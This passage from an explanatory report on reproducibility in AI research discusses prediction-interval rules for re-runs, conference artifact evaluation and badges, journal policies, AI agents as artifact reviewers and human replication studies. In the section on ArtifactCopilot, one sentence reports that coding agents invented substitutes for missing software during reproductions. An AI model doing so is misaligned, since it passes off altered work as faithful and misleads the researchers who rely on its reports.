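A CV* from two scores gives little indication of whether a gap is unusual for that experiment. For ReproBridge, Wang, Meng and colleagues therefore measured how much each experiment normally varies. Five people ran each experiment independently on separate servers, starting from the same version of the authors' code. They could use coding agents but had to inspect the scripts themselves and choose any unspecified seeds before seeing the scores. A score far from the published one was not an acceptable reason to repeat a valid run.

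The five scores give an interval in which a new faithful run should fall 95% of the time. The interval extends on either side of the mean by this radius:

```
radius = max( t × s × √(1 + 1/5),  0.01 × |mean| )
```

Here s is the standard deviation of the five scores. The multiplier t is 2.776 for a 95% interval, larger than the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. Under the square root, the 1 accounts for the variation of the new run and the 1/5 for uncertainty about the mean.

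Suppose five people get 71.0, 71.4, 70.8, 71.2 and 71.6.

1. The mean is 71.2.
2. The differences from the mean are −0.2, 0.2, −0.4, 0 and 0.4. Their squares add up to 0.40, and dividing by 4 gives 0.10, so s = √0.10 = 0.316.
3. The first term of the formula is 2.776 × 0.316 × 1.095 = 0.96.
4. The second term is 1% of 71.2, or 0.71. The first is larger, so the radius is 0.96.

The interval runs from about 70.2 to 72.2. A new run that scores 70.5 is compatible with the five earlier runs, but one that scores 69.5 is not. A score of 73 also fails, even though it is better, because it suggests the new run did something different.

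A confidence interval for the mean would be the wrong test here because it estimates the average, not the range in which a single new run might fall. It would run from 70.81 to 71.59 and exclude two of the five runs used to compute it.

The 1% minimum matters for experiments whose scores barely vary. If all five people got 71.2, s would be zero, and without a minimum a new score of 71.3 would fail. The minimum set the width of the interval for 197 of the 1,029 scores in the team's test set.

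The team used a published score for testing only if it also lay inside the interval. For 183 of the initial 1,463 scores, the experiment ran but the published score lay outside. That is a reason to doubt either the published score or the five people's reading of the paper, but the interval cannot show which is wrong.

The rule makes it easier for unstable experiments to count as reproduced. If the five scores were 65, 70, 72, 75 and 78, the interval would run from about 57 to 87. A rival method that scored 68 would fall inside it, so a successful reproduction would not show that the new method was better. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that five runs may not be enough to estimate the variation well. The calculation also assumes that the five runs are independent and faithful to the paper. If all five people misread the paper in the same way, the interval would look sound but be centered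 on the wrong score.

### Systematic and random error

Wang and colleagues use a simple model to explain why a re-run misses the expected score:

```
Y = μ + D + ε
```

Y is the score of the re-run, and μ (mu) is the average score the experiment would give if people ran it many times exactly as specified. D is the systematic deviation, the shift in that average caused by departing from the specification. The last term, ε (epsilon), is random variation that averages out to zero.

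Suppose μ is 71.2 and a team uses the wrong learning rate, which lowers the average score by 1.5 points. A single run might score 69.9 (71.2 − 1.5 + 0.2, where the 0.2 is random variation). Averaging 100 runs would remove nearly all of the random variation, but the average would still be about 69.7, so the team would be more confident in a wrong number.

If the paper doesn't give the learning rate, different teams will guess different values, so D will vary from team to team. The average squared error then has three parts:

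```
average of (Y − μ)² = (average D)² + variance of D + average of ε²
```

A good artifact can reduce the first two parts by including the learning rate, the right library versions and a script that calculates the score as the paper did. It cannot remove ε, because faithful runs still vary. If the artifact fixes the seed, a reader with the same GPU may get the paper's exact score, but only because the run repeats the same random choices.

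The published score is also a single observation that includes some luck, so the gap between it and a re-run's score doesn't show which of the two was unusual. A D of zero doesn't prove that the re-run was faithful either, since two different procedures can have the same average score. For this reason, Wang and colleagues also audited each run for copied or substituted numbers. They use the model to argue for better artifacts and did not measure D and ε separately.

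### The same re-runs under different rules

The rule for counting a re-run as a success strongly affects how reproducible AI research appears. The table applies five rules to the two re-runs that Arvan and colleagues counted as successes. The prediction interval is based on the assumption that five faithful runs would average the published score.

| Rule | 87.72 against a published 90.52 | 5.81 against a published 33.2 |
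|---|---|---|
| Any result at all | Success | Success |
| Identical result | Failure | Failure |
| Same conclusion | Depends on the scores of rival methods | Failure, since SpanBERT now wins |
| CV* | 3.13, with no pass mark | 139.92, with no pass mark |
| 95% prediction interval | Success if the five runs have a standard deviation of at least 0.92 | Success if it is at least 9.0 |

Arvan and colleagues used the most lenient rule, so their 25% is the share of papers whose code produced a number. If every ReasonBERT score had to match the published one, at most one of the eight papers would pass. The remaining paper would also fail if the re-run had to follow the original procedure, because Arvan's team trained for one pass instead of 200.

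The same rule can give different results at different settings. When Wang and colleagues narrowed their interval from 95% to 80%, the share of scores that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash reproduced from raw code dropped from 67.6% to 47.7%, even though the agent's runs were the same. A reproduction rate therefore means almost nothing without its rule, and rates from studies with different rules are not comparable.

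### The objection that re-running proves little

A re-run can pass the strictest of these rules and still repeat the original experiment's mistakes. *Replicability is not Reproducibility* (Drummond, 2009) argues against the common view that researchers should collect all the artifacts behind a paper to guarantee that its results are reproducible. "Reproducibility requires changes; replicability avoids them," Drummond wrote, and he considered replicability, by which he meant repeating the experiment unchanged, not worth having. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024) notes that he reversed Claerbout and Karrenbach's use of the two words. Gundersen similarly calls a successful repeat with new code and new data more telling.

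Several recent authors make the same distinction in different words. Ready Tensor's *Repeatability is not reproducibility* argues that a code repository that regenerates its authors' results shows only repeatability, and that independent teams need to verify that the results are correct. Gundersen and colleagues agree that self-contained, executable artifacts make a reported number easier to check, but consider them insufficient because the code may contain errors or may not do what the paper describes.

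*What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by “Reproducible”?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from metric learning, which trains models to judge how similar two items are. Papers in this field compared new methods with older ones but also changed other things, such as the procedure for adjusting the weights, so the new methods looked much better than they were. Anyone who re-ran the code would have got the same misleading improvement. But Raff and colleagues also place Drummond's paper among opinion pieces that offer no evidence that their proposals work.

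Wonsil, Guerra and colleagues (2025), in *Raising the Reproducibility Bar*, argue that easy re-runs can make research harder to scrutinise. They describe MERIT, a system that automatically reproduces models trained with the Tribuo machine learning library. A reviewer can use it to reproduce a model without checking that its design and settings match the paper. They also argue that reviewers' convenience encourages authors to build the simplest possible artifact, which may not help anyone understand the experiment.

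Wonsil and colleagues divide a reader's use of an artifact into five stages: obtaining it, setting up its software, running it, comparing the results with the paper, and understanding it. Existing tools mostly help with the early stages. Their model for the last stage is the artifact of ELISA, a system that lets virtual machines share data in memory. Its instructions include a commentary that links the paper's descriptions to the source code. Writing such a commentary takes a lot of work, so they suggest that language models could propose links for a paper's authors to check. They do not want language models to take over the reproduction itself, because that would replace one opaque method with another.

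The objection is strongest when nobody reads the code. If a reader asks a coding agent to re-run the digit project and gets back only "98.4%, reproduced", they learn nothing about whether the experiment was sound.

### What a working artifact makes possible

Wonsil and colleagues concede that MERIT is far better than no help, since researchers used to struggle to run each other's code at all. A working artifact also makes mistakes easier to find. Arvan, for example, needed the released code to find the all-zero embeddings.

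Wang and colleagues report a similar case from ICML 2026. The code released with *Effective Model Pruning*, a paper on removing unneeded parts of a network, gave all 10,000 images in one validation set the same label. An agent that ran the code as released got a loss (a measure of error) of 8.898, while the paper reported 2.303. After ReproBridge added a script that sorted the images by their true labels, the agent got 2.288. The gap between the first two losses shows that the released files could not have produced the published result, a problem that a reader with only the paper could not have discovered.

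Errors of this kind may be common. Wang and colleagues had AI agents compare the papers in their benchmark with the released code, and the agents recorded 238 contradictions. In one paper, the learning rate was 0.0001 in the text and 0.001 in the code. People have not checked the whole list, and the team did not test how much each contradiction changes the scores. When the paper and the code disagreed, ReproBridge followed the paper and recorded the conflict, so its re-runs did not simply repeat what the released code did. The team warns, however, that a repaired artifact can preserve a wrong assumption.

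A working artifact also lets readers start directly on the changes that Drummond wanted. In the digit project's container, a reader can try 20 other seeds, add new handwriting or tune the dense network as much as the convolutional one. If the ranking changes, the reader knows which change caused it. A reader without the code has to write both networks first, and any difference from the paper's results could then come from the new handwriting or from a bug in the new program.

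These wider tests should take less effort with a working artifact, because the reader doesn't have to rebuild the original experiment before changing it. The size of the saving is uncertain, since Wang and colleagues measured the effort of repeating experiments, not of varying them. Someone also has to choose the right change. In the metric learning papers, running the code unchanged would not have exposed the unfair comparison, but a critic could have used working code to give the older methods the same improvements as the new ones.

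## Checking artifacts before publication

Because many released artifacts don't run, some conferences have a committee run each one while its authors can still repair it. Arvan and colleagues want AI conferences to adopt this practice, known as artifact evaluation. Beyer and Winter (2025) trace it to two conferences on software and programming languages, FSE in 2011 and OOPSLA in 2013. The first committees looked for artifacts that were consistent with the paper, complete, well documented and easy to reuse.

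### How a committee evaluates an artifact

POPL, a leading conference on programming languages, has evaluated artifacts since 2015. Authors may submit an artifact after POPL conditionally accepts their paper, and the evaluation doesn't affect acceptance. The artifact deadline for POPL 2026 was 13 October 2025. The committee has about 40 members, mostly senior graduate students and early-career researchers, and each member reviews two or three artifacts.

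In the first phase, which POPL calls "kick the tires", reviewers had until 27 October to install the artifact and run a short test that should take about half an hour. Reviewers stay anonymous but can send the authors questions and error messages through the review website. The authors can repair the artifact, but it fails if reviewers cannot install it.

In the second phase, reviewers check the paper's claims one by one. POPL advises authors to list every claim, the part of the artifact that supports it, the command to run and how far the result may differ from the paper's. For example, authors might write that their tool passes 970 of 1,031 benchmarks in the paper but perhaps only 930 in a slower virtual machine. For the digit project, the author could state that a new seed may change the accuracy by a few tenths of a point. Reviewers still judge whether the margin is reasonable, but authors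 must commit to one before anyone sees the new result.

POPL tells authors to expect two or three days of packaging work. It recommends virtual machines over Docker because Docker images may fail on newer Macs. It also asks that the full evaluation take no more than a few hours, and suggests something like a screen recording for experiments that run for days. Reviewers can't run a recording, so this option would suit much AI research poorly.

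Systems conferences work similarly. Under the schedule in sysartifacts' *Artifact Evaluation*, authors at SOSP 2026, an operating systems conference, learned of their acceptance on 3 July and had to submit their artifacts by 13 July. Reviewers had two weeks for the first phase and about four more for the second.

SPLASH's *Call for Artifacts*, which covers OOPSLA 2026, lists problems that its reviewers often encounter. Some artifacts lack dependencies, and some fail on macOS although their authors promised support for any Unix-like system. Others run to the end, but reviewers cannot tell how to compare the output with the paper.

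### What each badge certifies

Committees award badges that the publisher prints on the paper's first page. Most use ACM's definitions, which sysartifacts' *Badges* quotes in their current version.

| Badge | What it certifies | What it would mean for the digit project |
|---|---|---|
| Artifacts Available | Relevant files are in a public archive with a permanent identifier | The code is on Zenodo and may or may not run |
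| Artifacts Evaluated – Functional | The artifact has documentation, belongs to the paper, is as complete as possible and runs | The training script works |
| Artifacts Evaluated – Reusable | The artifact is also well enough organised for others to build on | A reader can easily train the networks on other handwriting |
| Results Reproduced | Other people obtained the main results, partly with the authors' artifact | A reviewer trains both networks and the convolutional one wins |
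| Results Replicated | Other people obtained the main results without the authors' artifact | Another team writes its own networks and gets the same ranking |

For the last two badges, ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020) says new results have to agree with the original ones within a tolerance that suits the type of experiment, but need not be identical. Any differences should not change the paper's main claims. Gundersen and colleagues used a similar rule to decide whether a re-run was consistent.

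The same badge can mean different things at different conferences. ACM's definition of Functional requires the scripts to run, while POPL also tells reviewers to check that the results are consistent with the paper. OOPSLA awards Results Reproduced only if reviewers can confirm all but minor claims. If the paper claims to beat another system based on new measurements of that system, the artifact has to include the other system. But when a full experiment takes very long, OOPSLA lets authors supply small inputs and reviewers may skip the full run, so a Results Reproduced badge can rest on a reduced experiment.

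In 2020, ACM swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated", and its pages conflict about badges issued before then. According to the archived policy, ACM updated them all, but according to the announcement of the swap, it left them unchanged. For an older paper, the version number on the badge is the safest guide to which definitions apply.

### What AI conferences ask for

Most large AI conferences ask authors to describe their experiments or upload code, but do not have a committee run the code. The table compares three machine learning conferences, NeurIPS (2026), ICML and ICLR, with the computational linguistics conferences that share the ACL Rolling Review system. The last row comes from the *Call for Artifact Evaluations* of MLSys, a smaller conference on the systems that train and run models.

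| Venue | Written account | Code | Who has to run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026, main track | Compulsory checklist | Encouraged, up to 100 megabytes | Nobody |
| ICML 2026 | No checklist in the author instructions | Encouraged, and counts towards acceptance | Nobody |
| ICLR 2027 | Recommended paragraph on reproducibility | Encouraged | Nobody |
| ACL conferences | Compulsory checklist | Optional | Nobody |
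| MLSys 2026 | Appendix describing the artifact | Required for evaluation, which is optional | A committee |

NeurIPS comes closest to the wording of Arvan and colleagues. It tells authors that their code "ideally should be self-contained and executable" and requires an explanation if it isn't. It accepts special hardware and commercial software as reasons. But a container image with PyTorch is far too big for the 100-megabyte limit at NeurIPS.

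NeurIPS has stricter rules for papers whose main contribution is a dataset or a way of testing models. Their code must be documented, executable and submitted by the paper deadline. NeurIPS also runs automated checks on new datasets and may remove a paper if its authors later change the data in a way that invalidates the reviews. Datasets larger than four gigabytes generally have to come with a smaller sample.

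ICML considers code availability when deciding which papers to accept but doesn't require reviewers to look at the code, so authors could get credit for code that no reviewer has opened. ICLR encourages reviewers to look at the code but doesn't require it either. IJCAI encourages sharing without strictly requiring it, and expects authors who cannot share an implementation to describe the algorithm well enough for others to rebuild it.

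The ACL checklist covers topics including data collection, training set-up and computing costs. Under ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research Checklist* (2024), authors could answer "no" if they gave a justification, and a "no" was not grounds for rejection. Misleading answers can lead to rejection without review, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). Since EMNLP 2025, ACL conferences have published each accepted paper's checklist, so readers can compare the answers with what the authors released.

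MLSys checks artifacts much as the systems conferences do. In 2026, artifacts for accepted papers were due on 8 March, and MLSys announced the results on 16 April. It offers badges for availability, function and reproducibility. Authors have to state the minimum hardware their artifact needs, which helps MLSys find reviewers who have it.

### JAIR's four mechanisms

The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR) has published code and data alongside its articles since 1993. *Improving Reproducibility in AI Research* (Gundersen, Helmert and Hoos, 2024) describes four mechanisms for improving reproducibility that the journal added in 2024.

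The first is a compulsory checklist. For experiments, its items include how the authors set random seeds, how many runs they did and how they chose hyperparameters. Authors can leave items unmet if the article explains why. Gundersen and colleagues prefer a checklist to a free-form statement like ICLR's, in which authors choose what to emphasise.

JAIR also encourages structured abstracts, with parts for background, objectives, methods, results and conclusions. The objectives part should state exactly what the experiments are meant to show, which helps a second team decide what it has to confirm.

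The third mechanism is a set of four badges:

- **Open data:** all the data is in a public repository suited to long-term storage.
- **Open source:** all the code is in such a repository, with the exact version marked. As far as possible, this includes dependencies and the code of rival methods.
- **Reproducible research:** the article meets the criteria for both badges above and deals satisfactorily with the rest of the checklist.
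- **Independently reproduced:** a third party has confirmed the findings and published a report.

The editor in charge of an article awards the first three badges during ordinary peer review, to keep the extra work small. None of them requires anyone to run the code, so an article can receive the "reproducible research" badge before anybody has tried to reproduce its results.

Under the fourth mechanism, the reproducibility report, anyone without a conflict of interest can choose a JAIR article, actually repeat its experiments and submit a report, which JAIR publishes as a separate paper. The original authors normally get four weeks to write a response, which JAIR prints beside the report. If the attempt succeeds, the article earns the fourth badge, which JAIR can withdraw if a later report contradicts the first. The second team may use the original code or write its own, so the badge covers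 both of the outcomes that ACM separates as "reproduced" and "replicated", and readers have to open the report to find out which one applies.

JAIR accepts reports only on its own articles. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge is broader and becomes an official track of the NeurIPS conference that opens on 6 December 2026. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* covers studies, including failed reproductions, of any paper that a top machine learning conference or journal has published since 2025. Another journal, TMLR, reviews these studies. Both schemes reward replicators with a publication, but neither can stop a faulty paper from being published.

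### Whether the requirements have an effect

The reproducibility programme at NeurIPS 2019 introduced a checklist. Gundersen and colleagues cite a report by Pineau and others that the share of papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to nearly 75%, although sharing code stayed voluntary. Submissions also grew by 40%, which Gundersen and colleagues take as a sign that the extra work did not deter authors.

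The rise in code sharing is large enough that the programme probably contributed to it, but the comparison has no control group, and sharing was becoming more common in the field anyway. The growth in submissions is weaker evidence, because interest in machine learning was rising quickly at the time. Neither figure measures how much of the new code worked.

*Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) analyzed authors' answers to a checklist for language-processing papers. Authors promised to release code for only 46% of submissions. Reviewers rated the reproducibility of those submissions 8% higher than that of the rest, the biggest difference for any item on the list. Since reviewers normally rate a paper by reading it, the higher rating shows that promising code makes a better impression, but it is little evidence of whether a re-run would succeed.

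Committees that run artifacts find and fix faults, as SPLASH's list of common problems shows. It is harder to establish how much this helps later readers. Evaluation is usually voluntary, and authors who volunteer probably have better artifacts to begin with, so simply comparing papers with and without badges would overstate the benefits of evaluation. Badges also do little to distinguish between submitted artifacts, because almost all of those at POPL and OOPSLA earn at least one.

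Reviewers may disagree about which badge an artifact deserves. In *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had two researchers independently judge 24 artifacts from software engineering conferences with a detailed scoring guide. The two chose the same badge for only 54.2% of the artifacts. They disagreed, for example, about whether Functional requires a full reproduction or only a representative run. After the team rewrote the unclear rules, the two agreed much more closely on 60 other artifacts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.85 (kappa corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when two people always agree).

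### Workload, deadlines and rewards

Artifact evaluation takes a lot of work. Keahey and colleagues cite a survey of reviewers at SC21, a supercomputing conference, who spent an average of 13 hours on each artifact and 40 to 50 hours in total. By another estimate they cite, one artifact can take longer to review than six papers. EuroSys, a systems conference, needed 98 committee members in 2025, according to Wu and colleagues.

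At SC21's rate of 3.5 artifacts per person, a conference that accepts 5,000 papers, about as many as NeurIPS, would need around 1,400 people to give each artifact one reviewer. NeurIPS recruits many more people than that to read papers, but finding enough who can spare a week and have suitable GPUs would be harder.

cTuning, an organisation that helps run artifact evaluations, warns that retraining a deep learning model can take weeks or months, so committees cannot offer the Results Reproduced badge for every artifact. It usually asks authors for a small sample dataset. OOPSLA 2026 lets authors give reviewers anonymous access to a suitable machine.

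Artifact evaluation appears to be under strain at some systems conferences. Sysartifacts reports that the OSDI committee received 49 artifacts in 2020 and assigned each two or three reviewers, and that the overwhelming majority of authors applied for all three badges. Participation was 84% of papers in 2021 (USENIX, *OSDI '22 Call for Artifacts*) and 71% in 2022 (USENIX, *OSDI '23 Call for Artifacts*). For 2023, USENIX's *OSDI '24 Call for Artifacts* gives 58%, but another copy of the same call, sysartifacts' *Call for Artifacts*, gives 64%. In 2026, OSDI offered only the Available badge, which doesn't require the artifact to work.

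Tight deadlines make good packaging difficult. Keahey and colleagues note that in 2024, authors had 14 days between acceptance and the artifact deadline at one conference and 12 at another. They could start earlier, but many don't want to spend time packaging artifacts for a paper that the conference may reject, or to release code before a decision. *Reproducibility in NLP* recommends letting authors submit code a week after the paper. At its 2026 security conference, USENIX checked availability before final papers were due and left the functional and reproducibility checks until afterwards. In the first round, final papers were due on 15 January and decisions on the later checks came on 11 March. This schedule gives everyone more time, but if a check reveals a wrong number, the final paper has already been submitted.

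The rewards are small in comparison. A badge looks the same whether the authors spent two days or two months on the artifact, and Keahey and colleagues report that reviewers get no credit at many conferences. MLSys and SOSP now give awards for outstanding artifacts, and SOSP's chairs may also honour outstanding reviewers. Graduate students can gain early experience of peer review by evaluating artifacts. Keahey and colleagues think the best incentive would be credit for artifacts that lead to new research, similar to citations for papers. The obstacles they see are that people rarely re-run artifacts after the evaluation and that the libraries that index papers do not index the artifacts.

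A badge also records only that an artifact worked, or was available, on a particular date. Nobody has to maintain the artifact afterwards, and some badged artifacts have later failed to run. The Available badge helps because it requires a proper archive. Keahey and colleagues argue that artifacts need different lifetimes. A measurement of one generation of hardware may not be worth preserving for ten years, so authors could state how long they expect an artifact to work.

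### AI agents as artifact reviewers

Coding agents could take over some of the work. Wu and colleagues tested this with an agent named ArtifactCopilot, which follows a scoring guide they based on ACM's policy and interviews with 20 people who had reviewed, prepared or reproduced artifacts. Under the guide, only output that the reviewer generates counts as evidence for a badge, not the authors' saved results. The reviewer also logs every repair. Installing a missing package is acceptable, but changing the algorithm or the way the experiment produces its results rules out the Functional badge. This rule addresses the problem Matter found, in which agents invented substitutes for missing software.

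ArtifactCopilot works through the guide in a fixed order. At the end of each phase, a program checks that the required files exist, and a language model checks that the logs support the agent's conclusions. If either check fails, the agent must repeat or extend the phase. Fixed rules then determine the badge from the evidence.

The team compared the agent's decisions with human judgments on the 60 artifacts, 34 of which deserved at least the Functional badge. Every agent used the same inexpensive model, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, and reviewed each artifact three times, so each could wrongly award the Functional badge up to 78 times and wrongly withhold it up to 102 times. The error counts below follow from the team's reported rates.

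| Agent and instructions | Wrongly awarded Functional (of 78) | Wrongly withheld Functional (of 102) | Exact badge correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with ACM's policy | 36 | 11 | 39.4% |
| Codex with the guide and step-by-step instructions | 16 | 9 | 67.8% |
| ArtifactCopilot | 1 | 30 | 70.6% |

Given only ACM's policy, Codex passed nearly half of the artifacts that should have failed. ArtifactCopilot almost never did, but it missed 30 of the 102 deserved awards. In several cases it tried one documented way of running the artifact, hit an error and stopped, while Codex went on to try others.

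A conference could use an agent with this pattern of errors as a first filter, accepting its positive decisions and sending the rest to people. ArtifactCopilot awarded the Functional badge in 73 of its 180 reviews, so in this sample people would have had about 40% fewer artifacts to check. Each review cost 12.5 cents on average, which is negligible beside 13 hours of a researcher's time. The agent was much less useful for the Reusable badge, where it found only about half of the artifacts that deserved it. It was also inconsistent, giving the same badge in all three runs for just 32 of the 60 artifacts.

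The results may not apply to AI conferences, because all the artifacts came from software engineering and many AI experiments need far more computing. The same team wrote the guide, made the human judgments and built the agent, so the agreement partly measures how well the agent follows that team's reading of ACM's policy. The agent might do better with a stronger model.

Wu and colleagues also had eight researchers each review four artifacts, two with the agent's report and two without. Their average confidence was 4.06 out of 5 with a report and 3.63 without, and they reached the same decision as the report in 15 of 16 cases. The team takes this as a sign that the reports were consistent with reviewers' judgment. The reviewers may also have trusted the reports too readily, and a test with deliberately wrong reports would help tell the two explanations apart.

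## Replication studies carried out by people

An evaluation committee sees an artifact within weeks of its release, while the authors are still available to repair it. Most people who want to repeat an experiment come later and have only what is online. Two recent studies measured how often such attempts succeed. Gundersen and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce 22 well-known AI papers, and Muttakin, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research*, tried to run 100 artifacts from a software engineering conference.

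### Twenty-two highly cited AI papers

Gundersen and colleagues searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for experimental AI papers and took the ten most cited as of January 2018 from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. They excluded eight of the 30, including the first AlphaGo paper, because repeating them would have required collecting new data or getting special hardware. For the other 22, they looked for code in the papers, through Google and on the authors' web pages. Seven papers had both code and data online (type R4) and 15 had only data (type R3).

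The team spent at most 40 hours of focused work on each paper. It did not contact any authors, because it thought the published documentation should contain everything a reader needs. It started with each paper's main experiment, usually the first one, and moved on to the next if time remained. When the authors' code was online, the team ran it and wrote any missing parts. Otherwise it wrote the program from the paper's description.

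In the table, an experiment "matched" if it gave the published result or led to the same conclusion.

| Materials online | Papers | All completed experiments matched | Some matched | None matched | No experiment completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Replication succeeded at least in part for six of the seven papers with code (86%) and five of the 15 without it (33%). The samples are small, and by Fisher's exact test the probability of a gap at least this wide would be about 0.06 if code made no difference, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. If one more of the seven had failed, the probability would have been 0.17. The evidence looks stronger if only full successes count, with five of seven against one of 15 and a probability of 0.004.

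A full success doesn't mean that the team reproduced every experiment in a paper. The five papers with code that were full successes contain 55 experiments, and the team completed 19 of them. One paper without code, on an optimisation method inspired by bee colonies, was a partial success even though the team completed only eight of its 68 experiments and one matched the paper's results.

Papers with code no longer do better if one counts experiments instead of papers. Going by the study's percentages, 20 of the 45 completed experiments matched for papers with code, and 41 of 74 for papers with only data. Two papers cause this reversal, one with code that accounts for 24 failures and one with only data that accounts for 34 matches. Without them, the counts are 20 of 21 with code and 7 of 28 with only data. Counting papers is more sensible because experiments in the same paper tend to succeed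 or fail together, but a single paper can change the totals a lot.

The team ran out of time on 12 papers. It finished every experiment for only three papers, none of which came with code. For four of the seven papers with code, it stopped after 8 to 25 hours because some of the code was missing. The recorded hours can't be used to measure how much time released code saves, because the team entered the full 40 hours for attempts it gave up early.

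The papers' popularity probably raised the success rate. The median paper had 1,666 citations and even the least cited had nearly 300, so many people had already found the methods useful. Gundersen and colleagues acknowledge that the rate is therefore likely an overestimate. They also point out that the papers predate the checklists at AI conferences, so newer papers may do better.

Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, nevertheless used the two rates to estimate how reproducible the whole field is. Gundersen is one of the four authors. They had a language model read 56,800 papers from five AI conferences and note which ones linked to code and used open data. The share that did both rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. Another 27% of the 2024 papers used open data without sharing code. The estimate for 2024 is therefore:

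```
0.64 × 86% + 0.27 × 33% = 64%
```

The same calculation gives 28% for 2014. The remaining 9% of the 2024 papers used closed data and add nothing to the sum.

Coakley and colleagues call the estimate highly uncertain and calculate confidence intervals for both rates. With their method, the interval is 49% to 97% for six of seven and 15% to 58% for five of 15. The intervals don't account for uncertainty about the larger assumption that a typical 2024 paper with a code link is as reproducible as seven famous older ones. The language model checked only whether a paper mentioned a link, not whether the link worked or the code was complete. Replacing the 86% with the 25% that Arvan and colleagues found would lower the 2024 estimate from 64% to about 25%.

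### Problems with data and problems with code

Gundersen and colleagues also recorded 20 types of problem, which occurred 69 times in total. The most common, in 12 of the 22 papers, was an ambiguous description of how the authors had implemented the method or experiment. They then compared the 11 papers they had reproduced at least in part with the 11 they had not.

The team reproduced none of the five papers whose online dataset did not match the one the paper specified. It also reproduced none of the four papers that did not explain how the authors had divided the data into training, validation and test sets.

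Most problems with released code occurred in papers that the team reproduced. The team reproduced four of the five papers that came with code for the method but not for the experiments, and all four papers that left out random seeds. Compiled programs were the only problem associated with failure, and the team reproduced neither of the two papers that had them. The team concluded that authors need to document their data carefully, but that the quality of the code's documentation matters little as long as the code is available.

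The conclusion about code is stronger than the evidence supports. Most of these problems can be found only in papers that released readable code, and the team reproduced six of the seven that did. With only one failure, almost any flaw in the code will look harmless. In the team's statistical model, missing seeds even strongly predicted success, which is no reason to leave them out. The rule for success ignores unfinished experiments, so it also hides how much missing code hinders reproduction.

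The finding about data has a more plausible explanation. If the digits online differed from the ones in the 1998 paper, a perfect copy of LeCun's network would still give a different error rate. But all five papers with mismatched datasets were among the failures, and only one paper with code failed, so at least four of the five had no usable code. Code often includes the steps that load and clean the data, so part of the apparent effect of poor data documentation may come from missing code. The pattern could also be luck. If the five mismatches had fallen on papers at random, all five would have been among the failures about 2% of the time, and the team examined 20 types of problem, which makes such a coincidence more likely.

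The statistical model adds little support. It classified 91% of the papers correctly, but the team tested it on the same 22 papers they had used to set its 20 weights, one for each type of problem.

### One hundred software engineering artifacts

Muttakin and colleagues studied artifacts from ICSE, a leading software engineering conference. Many of these are tools for testing or repairing programs, not AI experiments, though some train language models. Of the 1,372 research papers that ICSE published from 2015 to 2024, 1,085 linked to an artifact. The links still worked for 941, and 796 of those artifacts contained something to run. The team randomly sampled 100 of the 796, with each year represented in proportion to its number of artifacts.

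The first author, who had 12 years' experience as a software developer, spent about 500 hours following the instructions in the 100 artifacts. When an artifact didn't specify versions, he chose software from about two years before the paper's publication. For one artifact from 2015, he recreated Ubuntu 12.04 in a Docker container because he could no longer get a computer that ran it. He stopped if he could not fix an error within four hours and the documentation did not help. The second author then spent about 150 hours on the failures. He retried all 37 artifacts that had not run at all and got one of them partly working by finding a missing parameter.

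Forty artifacts ran fully, 24 ran partly and 36 did not run. Thirteen of the 40 that ran fully needed no changes. The next table shows the team's results for the 64 that ran at least partly, with counts calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Result | Ran fully | Ran partly |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the paper | 14 | 0 |
| Matched only in part, or not at all | 12 | 8 |
| Output that the team could not check | 12 | 5 |
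| No usable output | 2 | 11 |

The 14% that matched is a minimum, because the team had no instructions or reference results for checking the output of 17 artifacts, and some of that output may have been correct. Eight of the 11 artifacts from 2021 ran fully, compared with seven of the 22 from 2024.

Incomplete descriptions of the software environment were the most common barrier, affecting 55 of the 60 artifacts that failed to run fully. Among these, 47 left out details of the operating system or hardware, 33 didn't list their dependencies and 30 didn't give versions. Of the artifacts with none of these three gaps, 79% ran, compared with 8% of those with all three. Ambiguous, incomplete or missing instructions were a barrier in 42 of the 60 failures.

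Some small omissions took Muttakin and colleagues hours to trace. They spent nearly ten hours on a set of Python packages with circular dependencies, a problem that exact version numbers would have prevented. They spent another five on a "division by zero" error caused by a Docker command that lacked the option to give the container access to the GPU. One requirements file listed more than 100 packages, some of them at locations on the author's computer. The author had apparently exported everything installed there instead of only what the project needed. Muttakin and colleagues call this configuration leakage and advise authors to test their artifacts in a clean environment.

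To check its record, the team asked four outside evaluators to repeat 20 of the attempts, and their results agreed with the record in 19. The one disagreement arose because an evaluator's computer already had a standard package of compilers, which the team's clean container lacked until someone installed it.

The paper's figures for effort are inconsistent. According to the abstract, 17.5% of the 40 working artifacts took little effort (less than two hours) and 82.5% took more. The results section lists 11 artifacts that took little effort, 18 that took a moderate amount and 11 that took a lot. By those counts, the shares should be 27.5% and 72.5%. The paper also lists 13 artifacts with no changes, six with minor changes and 15 with major ones, which leaves six of the 40 unexplained. These errors do not affect the main counts of 40 and 14, but they are a reason to check the paper's smaller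 comparisons.

### Documentation and containers

Muttakin and colleagues identify five parts of good documentation:

- an overview of the project and its files
- the operating system, hardware and outside tools, with versions
- installation instructions, including the versions of the programming language and packages
- the commands to run, with their settings and expected output
- instructions for checking the output against the paper

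None of the artifacts that lacked all five parts ran. Of those with two parts, 37.5% ran, and 55.6% of the ones that ran appear to have reproduced the paper's results. Of those with all five, 85.7% ran, and 83.3% of the ones that ran appear to have reproduced the results.

The last two figures probably mean that six of seven artifacts ran and that five of those six gave the published results, though 12 of 14 and ten of 12 would give the same percentages. Gundersen's 86% is coincidentally also six of seven and has the same wide margin of error. The paper also reports that only four of the 64 artifacts that ran at least partly had adequate instructions for checking the results. This is hard to reconcile with the first count, which implies that at least six artifacts that ran had all five parts, including those instructions.

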